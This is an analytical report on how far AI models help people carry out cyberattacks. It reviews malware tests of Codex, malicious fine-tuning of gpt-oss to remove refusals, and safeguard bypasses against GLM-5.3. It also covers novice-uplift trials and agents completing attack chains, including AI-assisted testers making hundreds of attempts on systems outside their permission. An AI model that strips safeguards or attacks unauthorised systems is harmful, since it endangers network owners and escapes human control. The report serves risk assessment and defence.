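OpenAI had the better evidence. It tested Codex on several malicious tasks, and for finding flaws it compared the model with the tools attackers already had, which is the right comparison for marginal risk. The results were also consistent with each other. Codex could write components but not whole malicious programs, so anyone using it for malware had to know which components to ask for and how to combine them. Most people with that knowledge could have written the components themselves, and novices, who had the most to gain, couldn't have combined them.

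Nobody gave Codex to novices and compared them with novices who had only a search engine. The tests measured what Codex produced when specialists used it, and the conclusion about barriers to entry was an inference from those results. The appendix also gives no success rates or numbers of attempts for the malware tests, so a reader can't tell whether Codex failed in five attempts or five thousand. This matters because Codex did much better with repeated attempts. The appendix is much more precise about accidental security flaws. The researchers generated about 30,000 samples of code for setting up encryption and found that the models often chose clearly insecure settings.

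Codex was new and few people outside OpenAI had used it, so the lack of discussion about it on criminal forums was also weak evidence of what would happen after a wider release. The interest in free models suggested a risk that OpenAI's controls could not address.

Finally, the verdict was about the research models in the paper, and the public was soon using different ones. Related models powered GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. In August, OpenAI began offering an improved version of Codex through its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model (OpenAI, 2021). The company reviewed applications and expanded access gradually, giving priority to applicants who had a promising use within its guidelines and seemed likely to explore the model safely. According to VentureBeat, it also limited how often users could send requests, to prevent malicious automated use.

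If OpenAI had underestimated the risk, it could have withdrawn the model, as it later retired the Codex models in March 2023. OpenAI also learned things from running the service that it could not have learned from tests. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that misuse through OpenAI's API often took different forms from those the company had feared most.

DeepMind published a paper and its collection of contest problems, but it did not offer AlphaCode to the public. Nobody outside the company could misuse the model itself, which makes the lack of misuse tests easier to defend. The published method could still help other developers, though training AlphaCode and generating its answers took far more computing power than a novice would have access to. OpenAI had also published its methods, so its control over the Codex service did not extend to models that others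 built with them.

### How the verdict aged

The judgement that Codex did not materially lower the barrier to writing malware was reasonable for the models of 2021, but evidence from 2026, including a controlled trial with novices and a rerun of that trial with AI agents, has superseded it for current models. Chen and colleagues correctly expected better models to find subtle flaws, as Claude Mythos Preview now does.

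In 2025 OpenAI released a coding agent, also called Codex, that could run programs and work on several tasks at once. By then the company was training the model itself to refuse requests for malware. OpenAI reported that the model refused 97% of these requests in a large set of artificial test cases and 98% in a smaller set written by its policy experts. The company also cut the agent off from the internet while it was working, so that the agent could not attack other computers.

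Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI believed a later model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had crossed a new threshold of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate attacks, but it treated the model as dangerous anyway and reserved its more sensitive uses for vetted security professionals.

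## Open-weight reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the model's chain of thought. Users saw the answer and a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI wanted to be able to monitor the full chain of thought, and believed this would work only if the model could express its thoughts freely. It therefore decided not to train the reasoning to follow its content rules, and did not want to show users text that might break them. The company also cited user experience and "competitive advantage".

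In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison took the last reason to mean that OpenAI didn't want rivals training their own models on o1's reasoning. He was unhappy with the decision because developers who build on a model want to see how it handled their prompts.

Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek let people read its model's full chain of thought, download the weights and read a paper on how it was trained. Once people had their own copies of the weights, DeepSeek could not change or withdraw them, as OpenAI still could with o1.

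### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek's licence let people use and alter R1 freely and train other models on its output, a process called distillation. DeepSeek also published several smaller models that it had distilled from R1.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) summarises how DeepSeek trained R1. DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model, V3, without showing it any human examples of reasoning. It used simple rules to reward the model for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning in a fixed format.

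The training method, called GRPO, scores each attempt relative to the model's other attempts at the same question:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

In the earlier example, three of eight attempts at the sorting program worked, so the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each working attempt therefore scores about +1.29 and each failure about −0.77. If all eight attempts work, or none do, the model learns nothing from that question, so training needs problems that are neither too easy nor too hard.

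This produced R1-Zero, which could reason but was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1 itself, DeepSeek used four stages:

1. It trained the base model on a small set of example answers.
2. It ran the rule-based reinforcement learning, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. It picked the best of the resulting model's answers, mixed them with other material to make about 800,000 examples, and trained on those.
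4. It ran reinforcement learning again, this time also rewarding helpfulness and safety.

A laboratory that copied DeepSeek's recipe could leave the safety reward out of the last stage and still get a model that reasons well. It would have to assemble its own training questions and write much of its own software, because DeepSeek published neither its training data nor its full training code. But R1-Zero had shown that a laboratory could produce strong reasoning without seeing o1's reasoning, so keeping that reasoning secret had given OpenAI only a short lead.

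### DeepSeek's warning and an outside test

*Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper in September 2025, with a statement on ethics and safety. In that statement, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) acknowledges that users can get the model to produce dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that improved reasoning gives such plans "better operational feasibility and executability". It adds that further training could compromise the safety protections of a public model.

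DeepSeek rated R1's own safety as moderate, about the same as that of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. It rated R1's safety as superior with DeepSeek's "risk control system" added. That system is separate from the weights, so people who run their own copy of R1 can leave it out. The better rating doesn't apply to copies without it, which an attacker would probably prefer. The warning came eight months after the release.

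The statement doesn't discuss malware, but outsiders had already tested R1 on it. In March 2025, Nick Miles of the security company Tenable reported on R1's attempts to write ransomware and a keylogger, which secretly records what a victim types. R1 could plan the programs and produce their basic structure, but Miles had to correct the keylogger by hand before it worked, and all the ransomware samples needed manual editing before they would compile. He thought R1 could still help someone with no experience learn the relevant concepts quickly.

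R1 was more useful than Codex had been, but an expert still had to finish the job. The test involved one skilled user, so it is weak evidence about novices or agents.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, a pair of reasoning models and its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that a determined attacker can retrain an open model, while the test its developers had usually relied on, counting how often a model refuses harmful requests, measures only the released version. So the OpenAI team retrained the larger gpt-oss model to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and in hacking, a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning. They did not release the resulting models.

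The researchers imagined an attacker with expertise in machine learning and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.

OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges to improve its hacking. The model had a web browser and a terminal with security tools, and the researchers blocked websites that gave away the solutions. They then tested it on professional-level challenges held out of training and on five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty. They expected a cybersecurity professional could complete all five ranges and most of the challenges.

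The extra training made little difference. The model's score on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error and remained below that of OpenAI's o3, a closed model. Every model, including o3, scored 0% on the cyber ranges unless the researchers gave it hints.

Removing the refusals didn't help with hacking because gpt-oss had never refused any of the hacking tests. The browser also helped little, since the model didn't try to use it in 74% of cases and found something helpful in only 4%. Most failures came from wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools, or giving up on a promising approach and guessing, and had little to do with security knowledge. One would expect such failures if the main obstacle was carrying out a long task, which gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to do.

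The team also tried training the model on successful solutions from a stronger one, and having it choose the best of several possible next actions. None of these methods added more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts could have worked better, but the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of the software for flaws on their own computer, but doing so on a victim's network would be much riskier. If each attempt had a 1% chance of setting off an alarm, the chance of making all 367 unnoticed would be 0.99³⁶⁷, or about 2.5%.

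### The argument for releasing it

Wallace and colleagues assessed whether the retrained gpt-oss reached "High", the level in OpenAI's safety policy at which a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. OpenAI had placed o3 below that level for hacking, and gpt-oss did worse than o3. The researchers also assessed marginal risk, or how much gpt-oss would add to the risk from existing open models. They gave this more weight than in OpenAI's earlier releases, because a developer can do little about an open model once it is out. They concluded that gpt-oss added little to what open models could already do, and these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

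For hacking, though, the study gives much better evidence on the absolute standard than on the marginal one. The researchers compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open models, R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, but only on biology. In the hacking tests, they compared it only with o3, which was available only through a monitored service, so gpt-oss could add to the risk even though it scored lower.

They may also have underestimated what attackers could do with the model. Their training set was small and contained no real zero-days, and they used simple software to run the agent. Other researchers had already improved results by dividing the work among several agents. But attackers who later found better methods would probably use them with a newer model, so this objection applies more to the newest open models than to gpt-oss today.

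Wallace and colleagues recognise that marginal comparisons can hide a gradual rise in risk to High or beyond, so they advise developers to consider absolute risk too.

The study also provides little evidence about novices. Wallace and colleagues expected most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who used AI to expand their operations, so they tested whether the model could break into systems, not whether it could help a beginner write ransomware. A model that fails every cyber range could still help someone who needs a few hundred lines of working code.

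Still, OpenAI measured a danger that DeepSeek only acknowledged, and did so early enough that the result could have changed its decision to publish the weights. The study also predicted that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

### The open models of 2026

Open models improved at hacking gradually. In November 2025 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model, particularly in hacking.

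The next summer's models were much stronger. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model from February. It was well behind the best American models. On ExploitBench, which gives a model known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and measures how far it gets in exploiting them, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%.

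CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but never refused to work on exploits in 10 ExploitBench tasks that stated no malicious purpose. Its safeguards evidently responded to users' stated purpose, so the model would often not have refused an attacker who didn't mention a victim.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes its performance on The Last Ones, the simulated company network in which reaching the database takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven of ten.

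The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it initial access. Their practice network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show that Kimi K3 could do the same to a company that monitors its network. Kimi K3 was weaker at writing exploits. It never gained full control of the target program in 41 ExploitBench tasks, whereas the strongest models did so in 20 on average. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of these tasks. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights.

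These results imply that defenders have only a few months before a new hacking ability in closed models reaches open ones. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag was shorter on brief, self-contained tasks than on the ranges, but AISI had fewer ranges and considers the evidence from them weaker. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a slightly longer estimate in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, based on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. For AI ability in general, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

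Open models were also cheaper to use. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

### Z.ai delays a release

AISI had warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 soon came close. The company announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back its weights until 28 August because the model had become better at finding software flaws than planned.

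Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports Z.ai's own test results. GLM-5.3 was slightly better than two leading closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at finding flaws, but worse by a larger margin at exploiting them. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and close to the 57% CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. The GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview scores come from different testers, but Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.2 was only three points above CAISI's, so the comparison is probably roughly accurate.

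Anthropic, which had restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, tested GLM-5.3 in September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own and that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits commercially from this conclusion, but CAISI separately found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open model at hacking so far.

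Irregular's tests were less alarming. The company reported in October that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open model, but it trailed the leading closed ones. The less alarming result is plausible, since completing an attack is a much broader task than writing an exploit for a known flaw.

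Not every novice can run such a model at home. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, according to Cornelißen, far more than an ordinary laptop has. But people can rent suitable machines by the hour, and a criminal who sells access to a modified copy only has to set it up once.

Z.ai used its two-week delay to have vetted security partners evaluate the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of hacking. Two weeks is enough time to find some serious flaws and warn the software's makers, but much too short for most people running the software to install the fixes.

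### The House chairs' report

In November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. They investigated how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, had used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

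The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which produced the report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, recognises that companies choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. It compares the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought for similar reasons and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace. Models could be harder to remove than the equipment because companies can adapt and rename them and build them into other products.

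The chairs also accuse Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. Willison suspected that OpenAI hid o1's reasoning to prevent this kind of copying.

On hacking, the report relies partly on Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3, and says that someone could remove the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars in computing costs. That is far less than the budget Wallace and colleagues gave their hypothetical attacker, presumably because it is easier to stop a model refusing than to teach it new skills. The report also mentions break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source Chinese tool for testing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model. The case suggests that attackers use open models, but it doesn't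 show how much worse this attacker would have done with something else.

The chairs recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building American open models to compete with them. Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

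These measures might make American companies less dependent on China but would do little about malware. Criminals could still download GLM-5.3, and they could strip the safeguards from an equally capable American model just as easily.

### Whether to keep publishing weights

Supporters of openness argue that defenders need these models too. A security team that finds a flaw in its own product can study it with an open model without sending the details to another company or applying for trusted access. The team can also rely on the model still being available next year. AISI counts it as a benefit that developers cannot change or retire an open model once people are using it.

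Open weights are also useful for safety research. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and test it on its own servers, while to test the full capabilities of closed models it used versions with some safeguards switched off, which the public cannot get. Independent researchers can repeat OpenAI's retraining experiment on any open model if they can afford the computing time, but with a closed model they can do only what its developer permits.

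Defenders have already used open models during real attacks. Hugging Face, where many developers publish their models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. Cisco has released open models designed to find flaws in code. Even Fasano and colleagues, who criticise GLM-5.3's safeguards, accept that the model can help people secure their systems.

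Papadatos, a safety researcher, told The Next Web that Delangue's claim was overstated because attackers such as ransomware gangs can change their tactics in a week, while defenders such as hospitals cannot. Hugging Face has skilled engineers who can start using a new model during an emergency. Most of the organisations that ransomware gangs attack lack such engineers, and would benefit from open models only indirectly, through better security products and quicker fixes.

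Closed services also help defenders learn about attackers, because a company that catches someone using its model to build malware can warn others. When an attacker runs an open model privately, the developer can't see how it is used. AISI accepts the benefits of openness but concludes that publishing the weights of a model with strong hacking abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

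Both sides might accept an open model that was good at ordinary work and bad at hacking. Airbnb's customer service, for example, doesn't need a model that can write browser exploits. But there is little evidence that developers can separate the two. OpenAI tried something similar with biology, halving the amount of certain biological material in gpt-oss's training data. After the team removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been reduced in this way. Hacking would probably be harder to remove, because it draws on the same skills as programming, which is one of the main reasons people want these models.

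The main thing a developer can still control is when to release a model. The US government has little say in this so far, because the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risks reportedly doesn't cover open models. A developer could wait much longer than Z.ai's two weeks, perhaps until the makers of important software had used equally capable closed models to find and fix the worst flaws in that software. But open models have trailed closed ones by only four to seven months, so a developer that waited half a year would risk releasing a model its competitors had already overtaken.

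## A controlled trial with novices, and its rerun with AI agents

CAISI, AISI and Irregular tested open models by having them attack practice systems. These tests show what a model can do, but only a trial with people can show how much it helps a beginner.

Meta ran such a trial in 2024 with Llama 3 405B, its largest open-weight model at the time. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024) describes how volunteers spent an hour on a simulated attack with only the internet for help, then an hour on another with Llama 3 as an assistant. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that neither the 31 novices nor the 31 experts did significantly better with the model.

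Everyone worked without the model first, so practice, tiredness or a harder second task could have hidden a benefit or created a false one. Wan and colleagues also acknowledge that success rates varied so much from person to person that the study could have detected only a large effect. A large effect was unlikely, though, because when they had Llama 3 attempt the stages of a ransomware attack by itself, it failed to exploit the target effectively or keep its access.

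### The RAND trial

AISI later commissioned a larger and better controlled trial from RAND, an American research institute. The trial ran between September 2025 and January 2026, and *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in May. RAND sorted 157 people by skill, from novices to people with technical backgrounds, and gave a randomly chosen half access to AI. Random assignment means a difference between the halves should come from the AI or from chance. If people had chosen for themselves, the keener or more skilled ones might have picked the AI and done better anyway.

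Participants had eight hours to work on three attack chains, each a series of questions leading through an attack from start to finish. The tasks involved network operations, taking control of operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Those with AI used five leading models of the time as chatbots, all able to reason before answering: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a chatbot of this kind only suggests commands, and the user has to run them and describe the results.

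Aguirre and colleagues found little evidence that AI enabled people to complete whole attacks. Completion rates with and without AI generally did not differ by a statistically significant amount at any skill level, and almost nobody finished the harder chains either way. On the easiest chain, the share who finished was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences could also have been due to chance.

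### What "not significant" means with 157 people

Researchers conventionally call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A real effect is more likely to pass this test when more people take part, and dividing the 157 participants by skill and by access to AI leaves far fewer in each group.

Suppose half of the participants were novices, about 40 in each group, and that 30% of those without AI finished the easiest chain, compared with 48% of those with it. The 95% confidence interval for that 18-point gain would run from about −3 to +39 points, so the result would be compatible with AI making no difference and also with AI more than doubling novices' chance of success. Even if the true gain were exactly 18 points, a trial this size would find a significant difference only about 40% of the time. To find it 80% of the time, RAND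 would have needed about 110 novices in each group.

Showing that novices gain more than technical people is harder still, because it means comparing two uncertain gains. On similar assumptions, the 13-point gap between them would have a margin of error of about 30 points. Aguirre and colleagues therefore describe the evidence for a larger effect on novices as limited.

So the trial doesn't show that chatbots were useless to beginners. The results from the harder chains are more informative, because so few people finished them. If none of the 78 or so people with AI had completed a chain, we could be 95% confident that the true success rate was below 4%, and one or two successes would raise that limit by only a few points. This is good evidence that few people at these skill levels could carry out these attacks with the chatbots of 2025.

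The speed figures need extra caution because they cover only people who finished. AI may have helped some slow participants finish who would otherwise have run out of time. Their slow times would then count in the AI group's figures, while similar participants without AI would be left out, making the AI look less helpful than it was.

### Why AI helped most at the start

Novices gained the most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every stage.

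This makes sense for chatbots. A person who has never tried to break into a computer may not know which tools exist, what their output means or what to look for first. The answers are much the same for most targets, so a chatbot can give them with little information about the specific one. Later steps depend on what the user has found on a particular machine, and the chatbot has only the details the user thought to mention.

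*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) describes in detail one such beginner, who was also one of the two researchers. She was a computer science student with about six years of experience in IT but none in hacking. Using an agent program with mostly older Claude models, she solved four of five challenges from Austria's national hacking competition, but failed to solve the fifth after 20 attempts and ten hours. She had not known "how and where to start", and the AI helped her mainly by laying out possible approaches and dividing the problem into small steps. One person with an IT background can't represent novices in general, but her experience fits RAND's explanation.

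Early help can also be hard to detect in the final results if most people fail the later stages. If AI raises the share of people who pass the first stage from 50% to 70%, but only a fifth of those who pass can do the rest of the task, the share who finish rises from 10% to 14%. That 4-point gain would probably be too small to detect in a trial of this size.

Safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of that group, or roughly 16 people, needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured uplift from the models as available to the public. Without refusals, the same models might have helped more, though probably not enough for most people to finish the harder chains.

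### The rerun with agents

In June 2026 RAND published a follow-up with a very different result, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent ran its own commands and solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

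The researchers gave the agent simple instructions that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a program got stuck. They concluded that anyone who could install Claude Code could now carry out attacks that had defeated both novices and fairly advanced users a few months earlier. They also thought it reasonable to assume that beginners could exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". Beginners used to have to find an attack script written by someone more skilled, but an agent can write and run one on request.

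No novices took part in the rerun, so RAND inferred this from how little the researchers did. The inference is fairly strong, since typing a plain request takes no special skill. A beginner might not recognise a stuck program or know how to install the agent, but Sperisen and colleagues point out that a chatbot can help with the installation. Almost nobody had succeeded on the harder chains unaided, so the uplift there for a beginner who could operate the agent would be nearly the agent's whole success rate.

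RAND saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. At least one attack may therefore have been easier than it would have been from scratch, so the times and costs are a little less certain. Sperisen and colleagues treat the reuse as a warning about real networks, where an agent could build on an earlier break-in that the owner had only partly cleaned up.

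Similar help was soon available outside Anthropic's control. GLM-5.2, the open model that CAISI rated about level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, could probably have produced comparable results with similar agent software.

### What changed between the two studies

The agent used newer models than the trial participants did, it had tools, and it did nearly all the work itself. Any of these could explain the difference in results, as could Claude Code's good design for this sort of job. Separating these explanations would require testing a 2025 model such as Opus 4.1 with Claude Code on the same challenges, and testing novices who use Opus 4.6 as a chatbot.

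*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about the human part, from a live university contest in which 41 participants had 24 hours and an AI assistant. Many participants blamed the AI for flawed reasoning, but the problem was often what they told it. Beginners wrote vague requests, left out important details, and sometimes repeated a request in the hope of a better answer.

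The researchers then ran autonomous agents on the same 17 challenges, which security specialists had helped write for the event. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost $96.32 to run. It wrote its own instructions and saw the results of its commands directly, so it didn't depend on anyone to describe them. But Tang and colleagues found that every type of agent software did about equally badly with weaker models. Removing the human therefore helps only if the model is good enough, which suggests that RAND's agents needed both their tools and their newer models.

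Some people with little or no hacking knowledge, however, used the assistant to learn what they were missing and then solved challenges they couldn't have attempted before. They probably resemble a determined novice attacker more than the average volunteer does, since an attacker can take weeks to learn and has something to gain.

### Separating reasoning from tools

RAND's two studies show that AI became much more useful for hacking, but they can't show how much of the improvement came from better reasoning, because the trial participants already had reasoning models. A cleaner test would vary how much one model reasons and keep everything else the same.

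Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Test*, did this with GLM-5.1, an earlier model from Z.ai. They gave it the source code of real programs and asked it to construct an input that would make the program take a particular path. This is part of the work of finding flaws, although it stops well short of writing an exploit. They set the model's reasoning effort to low, medium or high. In some runs, it could also use a checking tool that reported how close its latest attempt had come. These were the shares of the 60 tasks it solved:

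| Reasoning effort | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.7% | 25.0% |
| Medium | 3.3% | 28.3% |
| High | 18.3% | 38.3% |

Raising the reasoning effort from low to high added about 12 percentage points without feedback and 13 with it. Feedback helped more, adding between 18 and 25 points depending on the effort. But the model attempted each task only once at each setting, and 13 points is only eight tasks out of 60, so some of the apparent benefit of reasoning could be luck.

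The agent software made as much difference as either. At its default effort and with feedback, GLM-5.1 solved 23.3% of the tasks in Claude Code but only 1.7% in another general-purpose agent program, Terminus 2. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reports that in earlier tests, agent software also substantially raised models' results in every category of hacking challenge.

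Reasoning had a clearer benefit in a larger test. *CyberGym* (2025) measures whether agents can reproduce known flaws in real software when given the code and a short description of the flaw. With the same agent software and a limit of 100 steps, GPT-5 succeeded on 7.7% of tasks with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning. The comparison covered 300 tasks, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Two Claude models and a Chinese model, Qwen3, gained only modestly from reasoning. The scores are low by current standards, but they show that reasoning alone can make a large difference, and that its effect varies widely between models.

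Both tests probably understate what reasoning contributes, because they change only how much the model reasons when it is used. A model trained to solve problems through reinforcement learning keeps some of what it learned even when its user turns the reasoning down. Measuring the whole effect would require comparing the model with a version that never had that training.

Reasoning made almost no difference in another set of tests. *CT0* (2026) reports results for two large models, alias3-max and Mistral Large 4, on 40 security challenges divided into 171 subtasks. With reasoning at maximum effort, alias3-max got 97 subtasks right, against 96 without it, and Mistral Large 4 got 93 both times. Dividing the challenges into subtasks may have removed some of the planning that reasoning would otherwise help with, and the models had only five rounds to complete each one. On whole challenges, alias3-max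 did slightly better with reasoning, completing 17 rather than 13.

*CyberSOCEval* (2025) also found that reasoning models lacked the large advantage in malware analysis and threat intelligence that they had in mathematics and coding. This evidence is weaker because these are defenders' tasks and the test compared different models rather than one model at different settings.

In February 2026, AISI estimated the length of hacking task that leading models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. That length had doubled every 4.7 months since reasoning models emerged in late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. This trend fits the idea that reasoning matters but doesn't establish it, because developers also improved their models' tools, training data and general programming ability during those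 months.

A trial could separate the effects of reasoning and tools by giving each novice one of four versions of the same model: a chatbot or an agent, with low or high reasoning. Comparing any two versions with the reliability discussed above would take about 110 novices per version, or 440 in all. That is nearly three times as many people as RAND had, and it doesn't include a control group without AI.

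### People working with agents

Attackers can now get reasoning and tools together, so how much people gain from the combination may matter more than which of the two creates the danger. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Automation* using penetration testing, in which people try to break into an organisation's systems with its permission. They matched 40 participants into 20 pairs with similar experience and randomly gave one member of each pair access to Claude Code, running a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to find as many weaknesses as possible in a simulated company network.

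The people with AI scored 65.95 points on average, and those without it scored 26.75. The AI user did better in 18 of the 20 pairs, which would very rarely happen by chance. All 40 participants got into the outer part of the network. Of those with AI, 65% reached the internal part, compared with 15% of those without.

This result was much clearer than the RAND trial's, though it came from far fewer people. The effect was larger, and comparing people with similar experience removes some of the variation that can hide an effect. The researchers also chose a model that seldom refused to help. Their participants weren't complete beginners, though, so the results apply more to people who already know something about hacking. Experience also still mattered a lot, and the highest score, 158, came from someone working without AI.

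Yu and colleagues also ran the agent without a human partner. It scored 76 points, more than the average participant with AI, but never reached the internal network. They take this as a sign that people and agents can achieve more together than either can alone. That may be right, but they ran the agent only once, and seven of the 20 people with AI also failed to reach the network. An agent with the same 65% chance of reaching it would fail about a third of the time.

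The people with AI were also much more likely to attack systems they had no permission to touch. Fifteen of them did so at least once, compared with two of those without AI, and they made 505 such attempts in total, compared with 8. This is a serious problem for a company that hires testers. Criminals don't have permission anyway, but an agent that moves widely around a network may be easier for defenders to notice.

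It remains unclear whether agents help beginners or experienced people more. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, compared 120 teams that used agents with 958 that didn't, in a contest with 36 challenges. Experienced teams gained the most from AI and less skilled teams did worse, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). RAND's tentative results suggest that agents help beginners more. The contest is weaker evidence, because the teams chose whether to use AI. Task difficulty could also explain why the results differ. Experienced people would mostly succeed at an easy task without an agent, so they have little to gain, but on a hard task they may be the only people who can tell when the agent is going wrong.

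Even for strong teams, AI improved speed more reliably than the final result. In August, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that in Hack The Box's later results, teams with AI were faster, but the best human team still solved more challenges than the best AI team.

Beginners who succeed with AI don't necessarily become skilled. CyLab Security Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* (2026) describes six years of data from student hacking competitions. New entrants were better prepared than ever, but students who returned after AI tools became widely available improved at only about half the rate of those who had returned earlier. An attacker may be content to rely on AI, but could lose that help if the company hosting the model closes their account.

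### Prepared targets and absent defenders

All these studies used prepared targets. In the RAND challenges, each system had a weakness that could lead to the goal, and no one was watching for intruders. Real attackers have to find a vulnerable victim and may lose access as soon as someone notices them. Sperisen and colleagues argue that such tests are becoming too easy to be informative, and that future ones need active defenders, which would make them more realistic but also much more complex and expensive. The problem has since become more pressing. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra models have beaten even AISI's hardest practice network.

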